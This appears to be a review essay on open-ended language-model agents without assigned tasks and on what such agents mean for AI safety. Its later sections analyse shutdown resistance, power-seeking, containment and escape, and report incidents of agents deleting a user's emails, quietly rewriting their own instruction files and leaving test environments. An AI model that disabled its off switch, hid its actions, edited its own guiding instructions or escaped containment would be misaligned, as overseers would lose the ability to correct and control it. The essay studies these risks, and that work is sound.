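Six agents discovered that a block goes much higher if they throw it while jumping. The designers hadn't known that the island allowed this. They had asked GPT-5.5 to write the code for throwing, and it had added a rule they never requested. The velocity of a thrown object is

v = s·d + 6u + 0.35w

Here s is the speed the agent chooses (up to 10), d is the direction of the throw, u points straight up, and w is the velocity of the agent's body. If the agent stands still and throws a block straight up at full speed, the block leaves at 16 units per second. It leaves at 19.5 if the agent is rising at 10, and at 14.25 if the agent is falling at 5.

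In its sixth hour, Agent 1 found that a block thrown during a jump went higher than it had predicted. An earlier throw while standing had reached a height of 19.55. The agent predicted about 26 for the jumping throw, but the block reached 32.24. The agent wrote that it didn't fully understand the discrepancy, and suggested that the block had inherited some of the agent's upward speed.

The agent then devised a test of this. A throw made in mid-air starts from higher up, so if only height mattered, the block should always peak higher than in a standing throw. If the block also inherits the body's velocity, a throw made while falling should lose some speed. The agent predicted a lower peak, threw a block while falling, and measured a peak of 16.27, lower than that of the standing throw. Its explanation was right, but it had not found the figure of 0.35.

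Agent 1 recorded the technique and came to rely on it. When the researchers later deleted the technique from its files, the agent took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, up from 60 seconds. But it also put more objects on the Spire, probably because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.

None of the 26 agents running on Sonnet or Haiku made this discovery, but they had only ten hours, and only three of the Opus agents had made it by then. The Opus agents' reasoning wasn't always so careful. One concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because of its aerodynamic shape, even though the island has no air.

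### How much the instructions did

The researchers also ran five Opus agents without the file that called them curious, and cut the system prompt to little more than where the agent's files were and how to reach the island. These agents' range of activities wasn't clearly different from that of the original thirteen. The GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents had the full file and did much less. So the description seems to have been unnecessary for Opus 4.7, and it wasn't enough for the other two models. Those models also ran in different programming assistants, which may explain part of the difference in activity.

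This comparison separates the personality file's effect from the model's, but it doesn't remove every instruction. All five agents still received the reminders to continue. Their notes file was empty except for instructions to record techniques, label hypotheses and write down what would confirm or refute them, which is close to an invitation to experiment. The researchers also compared only the range of activities, and the published ratings of play come from runs with the personality file.

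*LLM Agents Beyond Utility* describes an agent with a much more direct instruction, which was to propose its own task at the start of each run. The agent then solved the task by writing and running code, and saved a summary for the next run. The system prompt also encouraged curiosity. This led the agent to look at the files around it, which it didn't do otherwise, but it often got stuck reading the same ones.

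Left to itself, this agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs that tested for square numbers. These are standard exercises for people learning to program, and the researchers concluded that the model was repeating common tasks from its training data. The agent also sometimes set itself a task it had already done, because it hadn't recorded the task. When a user asked for something more novel, the agent complied in the next run, but it didn't save the request, and the effect soon faded.

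The model was Qwen3-4B, which is far smaller than Opus 4.7, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of prompting alone. In both studies, though, the agents chose things that are familiar from human writing, with basketball, hearts and constellations in one and password generators in the other. *Is this machine playing?* argues that its agents weren't just replaying memorised examples, because the island didn't exist when the model was trained. That is convincing for what the agents learned about cubes and throwing, but less so for their choice of what to make.

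Instructions can also make an agent passive. *OpenLife* (2026) describes a group of agents running continuously in an online world. They mostly reacted to messages and to each other, and rarely started anything themselves. Their software's default prompt called the agent a personal assistant and included the line "You have no independent goals". The agents became more active after the researchers changed the system, but their activity still wasn't self-sustaining.

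### Reading without acting

The largest study of idle agents found far less activity. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) put ten language models in simulated public offices, such as a city budget team and a hospital planning its staffing. The files contained problems the agents could have worked on, including reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the records. The prompts were "Do what you want", "You have no assigned task" and an invitation to explore and decide what to do. Each run lasted up to 50 turns.

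The agents read the records in 96.9 per cent of the 1,800 runs with these prompts, but in 80.3 per cent they wrote no file and continued until they ran out of turns or time. They spent much of that time rereading files. When Kozachek and Srivastava instead asked for a short summary of the files, 86 per cent of runs produced something, though the agent read the records first in only half of them.

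Part of the inactivity came from the setting. In about a third of the runs without a task, the agent wrote that it needed an instruction, but it had no way to ask for one. Agents almost never wrote this in an empty environment with no office records. An assistant may have good reason to leave a budget file alone because it belongs to somebody, but that reason doesn't apply to a cube on an empty island.

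The results also depend on the models, most of which were small or fairly old and none of which was as capable as Opus 4.7. Under the open prompts, Gemma-3-12B never produced anything, Claude Sonnet 4 did in 32 per cent of runs, and Apertus-8B did in 90 per cent, although most of what Apertus wrote was boilerplate. These results show that a tendency to explore isn't a general property of language models that run without a task, but they don't contradict the results from the island.

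### Projects, experiments and philosophy

The agents in Szeider's study could do little besides store notes and send messages to a human operator, who could reply but couldn't start a conversation. The prompt told them they could do what they wanted. Szeider ran each of six models from 2025 three times. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent's final message in one cycle became a note to itself in the next.

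In seven runs, the agents gave themselves a project. One agent running on OpenAI's o3 read about how ants find food and invented a search method in which simulated ants also leave warning scents. It then wrote a program for the method and looked for bugs in it, although it could not run the code. In four runs, the agents experimented on themselves. For example, a Gemini agent predicted its first action in the next cycle, and was wrong. In the remaining seven runs, the agents wrote philosophy about their own nature.

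GPT-5 and o3 each spent all three of their runs on projects, and Claude Opus 4.1 spent all three of its runs on philosophy. If the type of activity had nothing to do with the model, a given model's three runs would all be of the same type only about 9 per cent of the time, but this happened with three of the six models. Szeider thinks the most likely explanation is the human writing the models learned from, and doesn't take the philosophy as a sign of self-awareness. The setting probably encouraged the philosophy too, because the prompt described the agent as existing in cycles, and an agent with only its own notes to work on has few subjects other than itself.

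Claude models that had only notes wrote philosophy, while those that had cubes built towers. These were different versions of Claude, but the contrast suggests that what an agent does without a task depends on its surroundings as well as its training.

*Wu-Wei in the Machine* (2025) proposes a framework for "goal-free" societies of language-model agents that have no extrinsic reward and act out of curiosity. It cites simulations in which agents organised events or found new uses for tools without external goals. But a curiosity reward is itself something to maximise, so the agents would still have a goal, though no assigned task. The social behaviour may also have come partly from the researchers. In one well-known simulation, Generative Agents, people wrote the characters' initial identities and memories.

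### Goals held lightly

*Is this machine playing?* describes the agents' goals as "held lightly", meaning that an agent could change or drop them as the activity developed. The agents on the island still set themselves goals almost constantly, such as reaching the Spire or completing a circle of hops. They most clearly lacked a goal when they were resting, and then they hardly acted at all. Their lightly held goals are therefore not good evidence that agents don't need goals.

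The ratings couldn't have revealed much play without goals anyway. On the scale for self-direction, someone who fiddles with magnetic rods without aiming at any result scores 0. Someone who sets out to build a tower and finishes it despite some problems scores 50, and someone who starts a tower but then changes the goal to a bridge scores 100, the maximum.

It can also be hard to tell whether a goal has changed. Agent 1 tried to put the ring on top of the Spire, but the ring was too wide. It then tried a lower platform, failed again, and left the ring in a third place. We could say it dropped two goals, or that it had one broader goal all along, to put the ring somewhere high. Rajcic and Søgaard raised the same difficulty about the mouse and its cheese.

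In one of the paper's main examples of playing for its own sake, an agent seems to have held firmly to a goal it had chosen freely. Agent 10 wrote a program to juggle two blocks and got 50 successful cycles out of 50 in 2.4 seconds, but a single throw takes about 2.6 seconds to go up and come down. The agent realised that the program had been catching the blocks again before they had properly left. It cancelled the record, added a pause, and completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. Nobody would have noticed if it had kept the false record, so it applied a stricter standard than it needed to.

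An agent can also persist too long with a goal it chose itself. In December 2025, AI Digest (2025) told a group of agents to choose their own goals for a week. Several wrote long reports on computer bugs until an organiser pointed out that the bugs were mostly the agents' own mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two and a half days trying to receive a single file.

These cases support the view that an agent needs goals but may choose and discard them for itself. They count against the view that an agent needs a fixed goal, unless these agents had some lasting aim behind all the others, such as doing something interesting. From that aim, we could have predicted that agent 12 would refuse to draw the same thing twice, but not that it would draw while agent 9 climbed. That aim also fits the juggling record no better than many others would.

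### Whether the motivation is intrinsic

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) argue that current language-model agents have no intrinsic motivation. The agents act only on external inputs, and a program runs the model in a loop that it can't refuse. Nothing that happens during a run changes the model itself. They also hold that real intentions require consciousness, which they think these systems lack.

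The island gives some support to the first point, since the agents often stood still until the next reminder. But the reminder was only an instruction to continue and didn't suggest basketball. The agents had to produce some text, but a single full stop was enough, so they could also decline to do anything on the island. The point about learning is right about the model's weights, but it matters less than it sounds, because an agent's files could also hold a skill, and deleting a paragraph could remove it. The agents' behaviour can't settle whether they are conscious, and *Is this machine playing?* leaves open whether they enjoyed anything.

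Antonio Norelli, another of the lead researchers, made a stronger claim, quoted in *Media Monitor* (2026), that the missing piece in AI was a machine that could learn without demonstrations or rewards. The agents did learn this way during their thirty hours on the island. But the model had already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers usually follow this with training that rewards good answers. The agents needed no further rewards because of this earlier training.

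These agents weren't intrinsically motivated in the technical sense, because nothing computed a reward from their surprise or progress while they ran. Whether they were in Ryan and Deci's sense depends on whether they found any satisfaction in what they did, which nobody knows. They come closest under Berlyne's criterion, which requires only that a motive rest on comparing pieces of information. Agent 1 expected a height of 26, observed 32, and went to find out why, although nothing depended on the answer. It may have done so because people who write about experiments do the same. That would explain where the disposition came from, just as evolution may explain why animals explore, but it wouldn't show that the agent was investigating for the sake of something else.

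## What open-ended agents mean for safety

A common worry about advanced AI is that a machine with a fixed goal, whatever the goal is, has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* adds that systems which keep pursuing a preferred state as circumstances change can become hard to predict, interrupt and govern. Some people have hoped that an agent without a fixed goal would be easier to correct, since it seems to have less reason to resist, but that depends on what drives the agent instead.

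### The hope and a doubt about it

In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah suggested alternatives to giving a machine exactly the right function to maximise, because a small mistake in that function could be disastrous. People could give a machine tasks in ordinary language, and it would use common sense to infer that they don't want it to stop them from changing their minds. Or many limited services could divide up the work. One might spend an hour making a plan, and another might spend an hour on the next step and leave instructions for whatever follows. Shah argued that nobody knew enough to rule out such systems, but he didn't claim to know how to build them.

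These designs still have goals in some senses, since the planner is trying to make a good plan. But its goal lasts an hour, so it has little incentive to avoid being switched off afterwards. Shah's hope therefore depends on goals being short-term or easy to revise. He wasn't proposing to replace goals with curiosity or entropy.

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, replied in the comments that the two approaches seemed about equally unpromising. Dai, the reader who said goal-directed agents were efficient "for free", also named two other advantages of such agents. One is that researchers already have theory about them, which might eventually let them work out rigorously whether a design is safe. The other is that most alternatives keep a person in charge, so they inherit that person's weaknesses, such as being open to manipulation.

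Shah thought an informal solution would probably be good enough, and pointed out that a machine's goal has to come from people too. Dai answered that the goal could refer to what people would want under better conditions, whereas the people giving daily instructions might be corrupted before they thought of deferring to anyone wiser. Dai's answer shows that removing the lasting goal moves some of the danger to the people in charge, but it doesn't refute Shah's claim that safe alternatives are possible.

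### An off switch in the two-room world

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) models shutdown as a set of states that an agent can't leave. The left room in the two-room world, where the only action is to stay put, fits this description. If we treat that room as an off switch, the reward maximiser switches itself off every time, because its designer rewards it for doing so. The path-entropy agent switches itself off about once in 262,145 starts, and no reward would change that rate.

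The agent would also interfere with a person who tried to switch it off. Suppose someone is about to press the switch and the agent has four actions. One disables the switch, after which the agent can choose freely among four actions forever. The other three let the shutdown happen. With a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the switch has a weight of 4⁹ = 262,144, and each of the others has a weight of 1, so the agent allows the shutdown only about once in 87,000 times. With a discount factor of 0.5, it disables the switch only 57 per cent of the time, because later choices count for much less.

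The same calculation made the path-entropy agent go to its food when it was hungry. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' simulations had no person with an off switch, but the formula treats a shutdown the same as an empty energy store. It is therefore hard to remove the agent's resistance to being switched off without also removing its useful habit of looking after itself.

Empowerment has a similar effect. When an agent is off, nothing it does affects what it observes, so its empowerment is zero. The hub in the two-room world offers no one-step empowerment either. But if just one of the agent's actions there led somewhere different and the agent could come back, the hub would offer 1 bit of empowerment, and the agent would prefer the hub to being off.

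*Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that agents can seek power as an end in itself as well as a means to reward. Suppose two regions give the same immediate reward, but one offers more control. An agent that looked only at immediate reward would be indifferent between them, while an agent seeking empowerment would choose the region with more control.

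They also try to extend this to AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable hypothesis about its environment and picks the action with the highest expected reward. They show that a learning version of AIXI approaches the optimal policy as it learns. This closes the gap between an estimate of empowerment and its true value, but it doesn't show that the agent moves to places where the true value is higher. The example of the two regions therefore supports their conclusion better than the proof does, and they report no experiments.

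### Why ordinary goals may also favour staying on

Path-entropy and empowerment agents seek options for their own sake. An agent with an ordinary goal may seek them as a means, because options are useful for many goals. This idea is known as instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of it for Markov decision processes.

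They define the power of a state s as how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

V\*(s) is the largest expected sum of discounted rewards the agent can get from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't change. The fraction in front puts the result on the same scale as a single reward. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that is switched off stays in one state, so its power is the average reward, ½. An agent that can stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there can choose the larger of two rewards, which is ⅔ on average.

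Here, "most" reward functions means most of the ways to shuffle a given set of rewards among states. Suppose an agent can end up switched off, in room A or in room B, and the rewards for staying in these states are 3, 1 and 0, in some order. Being switched off is best in only two of the six possible assignments. If there were 100 rooms and all the rewards were different, it would be best in only 1 of every 101 assignments.

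The theorems apply to MDPs with finitely many states and to agents with optimal policies. For agents that discount later rewards, the theorems also require one part of the environment to contain a relabelled copy of another. For instance, a room with three connected states might contain a copy of a room with two. The result about shutdown applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, make it better to avoid a nearby ghost than to die, because dying leads to a single final screen while staying alive leaves thousands of other possibilities.

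Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents that discount future rewards very little would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated environments, and that designers try to choose good reward functions rather than picking them at random.

### How much the theorems show

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that the theorems are a weak basis for predicting catastrophe. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank. Agents usually have several goals, and some of those goals limit what an agent will do to achieve the others. Even an agent that pursues power might not pursue enough of it to disempower humanity.

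Thorstad also objects that resisting shutdown is different from trying to take over, since an agent could want to keep running so that it can help people. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Thorstad cites, found that superintelligent agents may favour keeping their options open. But Gallow argues that disempowering people could remove options, since it might leave fewer agents to interact with.

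Another objection is that counting the shuffled versions of an agent's rewards helps predict how real agents behave only if training could easily have produced those versions, which the theorems don't establish. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 3 for being switched off and at most 2 for anything else. Most ways of shuffling its rewards would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent maximises the rewards it actually has, so it will switch itself off.

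This last objection doesn't apply to a path-entropy agent, because we know its objective and don't need to count reward functions. The distinction between staying on and taking over still matters. Path entropy grows slowly with the number of options, so doubling the available actions adds 0.69 nats per step, whether from four to eight or from 4,000 to 8,000. But the agent never has enough options, and it takes other people's interests into account only if doing so happens to make its own future more varied.

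One of Thorstad's objections imagines that designers replace the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. By Turner and colleagues' counting argument, the agent would now go to Dreamland under most reward functions, so the threat would be easy to remove. If we reply that a clever agent would see that the states are all much alike, we can no longer rely on counting states to predict that it would avoid shutdown.

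Dreamland would work as a safety device for a path-entropy agent, through the same effect as the roulette wheel. If we replaced the left room with a Dreamland of 100 states, going left would have a weight of 100⁹ and going right a weight of 4⁹, so the odds of the agent going left would be nearly 4 trillion to one. But an agent in Dreamland does no useful work, and it would resist anyone who tried to take it out or cut its power.

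### Which intrinsic rewards allow shutdown

Some intrinsic rewards don't make an agent defend its off switch. The table covers only agents that look ahead and know what the switch does.

| What the agent maximises | What it loses if switched off | When it has nothing to lose |
|---|---|---|
| Path entropy | All its later choices | When it will have no choices anyway |
| Path entropy relative to choosing evenly | Nothing | Always |
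| Empowerment | Influence over what it observes | When its actions make no difference |
| Prediction error | Later surprises | When it can predict everything else |
| Learning progress | Whatever it could still learn | When there is nothing left to learn |
| Success at self-set goals | Goals it hasn't reached | When it has reached them and doesn't count later ones |

The simplest way to make a path-entropy agent indifferent to shutdown is to measure its entropy relative to choosing evenly among its available actions. This removes its preference for staying alive, so in the example with four actions, it would disable the switch only a quarter of the time, by chance. But it would also have no reason to recharge its battery.

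An agent that seeks learning progress can accept shutdown once it has finished learning, but until then it would have a reason to protect its remaining practice time. If there were always more to learn, it would always have that reason. The more closely such an agent fits the usual idea of open-endedness, the less likely it is to reach a point where it would lose nothing by being switched off.

Agents rewarded for finding surprises learned to avoid dying in some of the games that Burda and colleagues tested. But an agent that gets a bonus for visiting new states could press its own off switch once it has explored everything else.

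Whether an agent with self-set goals has a reason to resist being switched off depends largely on how far ahead it plans. An arm trying to push a ball to a target has no reason to resist once the ball is there, unless it also counts its success at later goals. Language-model agents don't compute any of these rewards while they run. The agents on the island sometimes rested, and their world was reset every hour, but they couldn't prevent the resets, so the study didn't test whether they would accept being shut down.

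### Creativity and control

Even an agent that accepted shutdown would be safe only if people knew when to switch it off. That is hard to know with open-ended systems because people build them to produce things nobody expected.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes three levels of purpose that can differ from one another. The designers have an ideal objective, such as useful inventions that do no harm. They write explicit incentives into the search, such as a reward for novelty. If the search produces agents that can learn, those agents develop incentives of their own. For example, evolution favoured survival and reproduction, but people came to want food and sex, and they now use birth control to have sex without reproducing.

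The explicit incentive in an ordinary project usually states directly what the designers want, but in an open-ended project it is more like a guess about which conditions will lead to good inventions. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone who regulates an economy or decides which research to fund. They imagine one society where scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and another where a central agency controls what they study and publish. The first society would probably discover more, including new weapons, while the second might discover very little.

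They also point out that it can be good for agents' goals to diverge from what a search selects for. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but much of what people value, including art and justice, would disappear if everyone tried only to have as many descendants as possible. We approve of this divergence because we judge it by our own values. If we designed the search, we would be in the position of someone who had wanted the descendants, and the agents could end up pursuing something other than what we wanted.

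Hughes and colleagues (2024) warn in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that new knowledge can be used for harm as well as good, and that the danger grows when the system acts on it immediately. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds new and can learn from. If its products became too complicated for people to understand, they could no longer guide it, and by this definition it would no longer be open-ended for them. So making the system understandable is part of making it useful. But guiding it is harder than guiding an ordinary learner, because there is often no clear objective to adjust.

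*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same definition to argue that a safety test can go out of date. If an observer stops learning, the system will always go on to produce things that are harder for that observer to predict than earlier ones. A system that passes a test today may therefore produce something dangerous next year. This argument is sound, but it rests on only half of the definition. Under the other half, an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what comes next, so the argument favours continuous monitoring over a single test.

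Sheth and colleagues also report incidents with OpenClaw, a system for running AI agents. One agent had been told to ask for confirmation before acting. It lost that instruction when the software shortened its working memory, and it began deleting the user's emails. The user couldn't stop it remotely. Another agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing how it should behave, and nobody noticed for two weeks that its behaviour had changed.

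The agent that rewrote its instructions is the more relevant example, because it changed the text that was supposed to guide it. The agent that deleted emails was still working on its assigned task, so the incident is better evidence of unreliable memory than of open-endedness.

Self-set goals can also drift when the software, including the reward, is working as designed. For example, a household robot that practises whatever it is improving at might become very good at opening locked cupboards, and the user might not find out until something was missing.

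Failure is also harder to recognise without a task. Ecoffet and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt again. We know this is a failure because the robot is meant to clean. If a robot with no assigned task did the same thing, we would have to decide whether it was malfunctioning or learning what happens when a bag is punctured.

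### Whether useful agents must be hard to control

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that these conflicts are unavoidable in generally intelligent machines. Such machines would need autonomy, creativity, self-motivation and lifelong learning, which would also allow them to deceive and disobey. Minai proposes aiming for "bounded alignment", in which an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what we expect of well-behaved people and trained animals.

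Minai considers self-preservation one of the basic drives that any generally intelligent agent needs, because animals have it. But as with goals, the fact that evolution gave animals a drive is weak evidence that engineers must give it to machines. An agent with a different entropy formula, or one that works for an hour at a time, doesn't need to preserve itself. The comparison with people is also too reassuring when machines are very capable. A person who is almost always well behaved can do only limited harm on a bad day, but a system running in millions of copies could do much more.

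Van Lier and colleagues agree that full alignment is impossible, partly because people disagree about values and change them over time. They ask what would make the remaining risk acceptable, and compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, but the designer can limit how far they fall and choose what they land on. Van Lier and colleagues want the risk from an open-ended robot to be limited in the same way, justifiable to the people who bear it, and open to reassessment as people learn more. A risk isn't acceptable just because the robot's makers have tried everything they could think of.

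This gives designers a more useful target than perfect alignment, because they have to consider who could get hurt and whether the damage could be undone. They still need a way to estimate the risk from behaviour the robot hasn't learned yet.

### Contained worlds

The most direct precaution is to let an agent explore where it can't do much harm. The island in *Is this machine playing?* had no connection to the internet, so its agents could spend thirty hours throwing rocks without affecting anyone. This shows that containment is practical for research on such agents, but it doesn't show whether containment would stop an agent that tried to escape, since nothing suggests that these agents tried.

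Other agents have left their test environments when they could. In Song and colleagues' experiments, a Qwen model ended up on the real internet, probably just by following links.

A path-entropy agent would have a reason to leave its enclosure for a place with more available actions. For example, if it had four actions inside and found a one-way exit to a world with eight, it would choose the exit over staying by odds of 512 to one, given a discount factor of 0.9. Containment would depend on the agent never finding a way out, even though its objective would reward it for looking for one.

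Contained worlds also differ from the places where people want to use the agents. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many near-term failures to come from this difference, because open-ended search on real robots is usually too expensive. They suggest training agents in a rough simulation and testing them in a more accurate one. This would be much cheaper than using real robots, but they did not try it, and the accurate simulation could still leave out whatever causes the failure.

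Van Lier and colleagues propose releasing robots in stages. Developers would first establish what a robot can and can't do, and experts would then decide where it could safely work. Next, the robot would learn in an organisation such as a museum or hospital, where several overseers could stop or retrain it. The behaviours they approved would form an "authorised envelope", which would limit what the robot could learn in private homes. The approach resembles how we license people to keep some animals, but it has not been tried. The hardest technical step is keeping the robot inside the envelope while it continues to learn.

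### Purposes and limits

Giving a robot a purpose can narrow what it practises, as it did for Cartoni and colleagues' simulated arm. But that small experiment measured the arm's skill, not whether it would avoid harmful ways of practising. A robot with a clear purpose, such as learning about kitchen knives, could still be dangerous.

Limits on exploration address harm more directly. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping an agent close to behaviour that people know to be safe, or giving it a "novelty budget" that restricts how much each product can differ from the last. Hughes and colleagues suggest penalising large effects on the environment. Some of these methods come from ordinary reinforcement learning, but Sheth and colleagues offer their suggestions as research directions, not complete solutions. Too small a novelty budget would also stop the agent from discovering anything interesting.

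The basic difficulty, which Ecoffet and colleagues call selective discovery, is how to find good things without ever trying catastrophic ones. They propose a simple test in which novelty search must find as many new behaviours as possible without once crashing a robot into a wall. An ordinary search learns that crashing is bad by crashing. To avoid even the first crash, it has to predict which behaviours are dangerous before trying them, when it has the least data about them.

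Designers can also set limits on path-entropy agents by choosing what ends a run, because these agents avoid terminal states, such as the pole on the cart tipping too far. In a simulation, designers could end the run whenever the agent did something forbidden. This method becomes risky outside the simulation. The agent can't change a rule in the simulator's code, but a real shutdown depends on a person noticing the offence and pressing a switch. The agent could avoid that shutdown by behaving well, but also by hiding what it did or disabling the switch.

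People could also guide the search by choosing which results to keep. Breeders produced tame foxes in about 30 generations, which shows that selection can make the products of an open-ended process much friendlier. Ecoffet and colleagues compare this with the release of cane toads in Australia, which did great ecological damage without solving the problem the toads were meant to solve. Unlike the people who released the toads, the breeders could inspect each generation before choosing the next. Selection by people therefore works best when the system produces things slowly enough for them to examine. Sheth and colleagues suggest having automatic monitors check everything and pass only worrying cases to people, but the monitors would have to recognise dangers that nobody had seen before.

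### Giving the options to people

An agent could also try to increase a person's empowerment instead of its own. Suppose a person has four options with different results, one of which is to switch off the agent. That gives the person 2 bits of empowerment. If the agent disabled the switch, the person would have only three options, or 1.58 bits. An agent that looked one step ahead would therefore leave the switch alone.

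This could reverse if the agent looked further ahead. If the agent enabled the person to do many more things, switching it off would reduce the person's later empowerment. The agent would then have a reason to talk the person out of it, or even to disable the switch, to preserve the person's future options.

Turner and colleagues cite several studies in which agents that maximised a person's empowerment were helpful, and one in which an agent that minimised it behaved like an opponent. Ellis, Myers and colleagues have since trained a language model with a similar objective. Human empowerment therefore has more experimental support as a way to make agents helpful than most of the other remedies have as ways to make them safe. But the calculation above suggests that an agent could be helpful in these settings without accepting correction.

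People also don't always want more options. Someone who throws away their cigarettes is deliberately giving up an option, and an agent that maximised their empowerment might take them back out of the bin. When two people want different things, giving one of them more control can leave the other with less, and the formula doesn't determine whose control should count. Someone would have to give the agent another standard for deciding.
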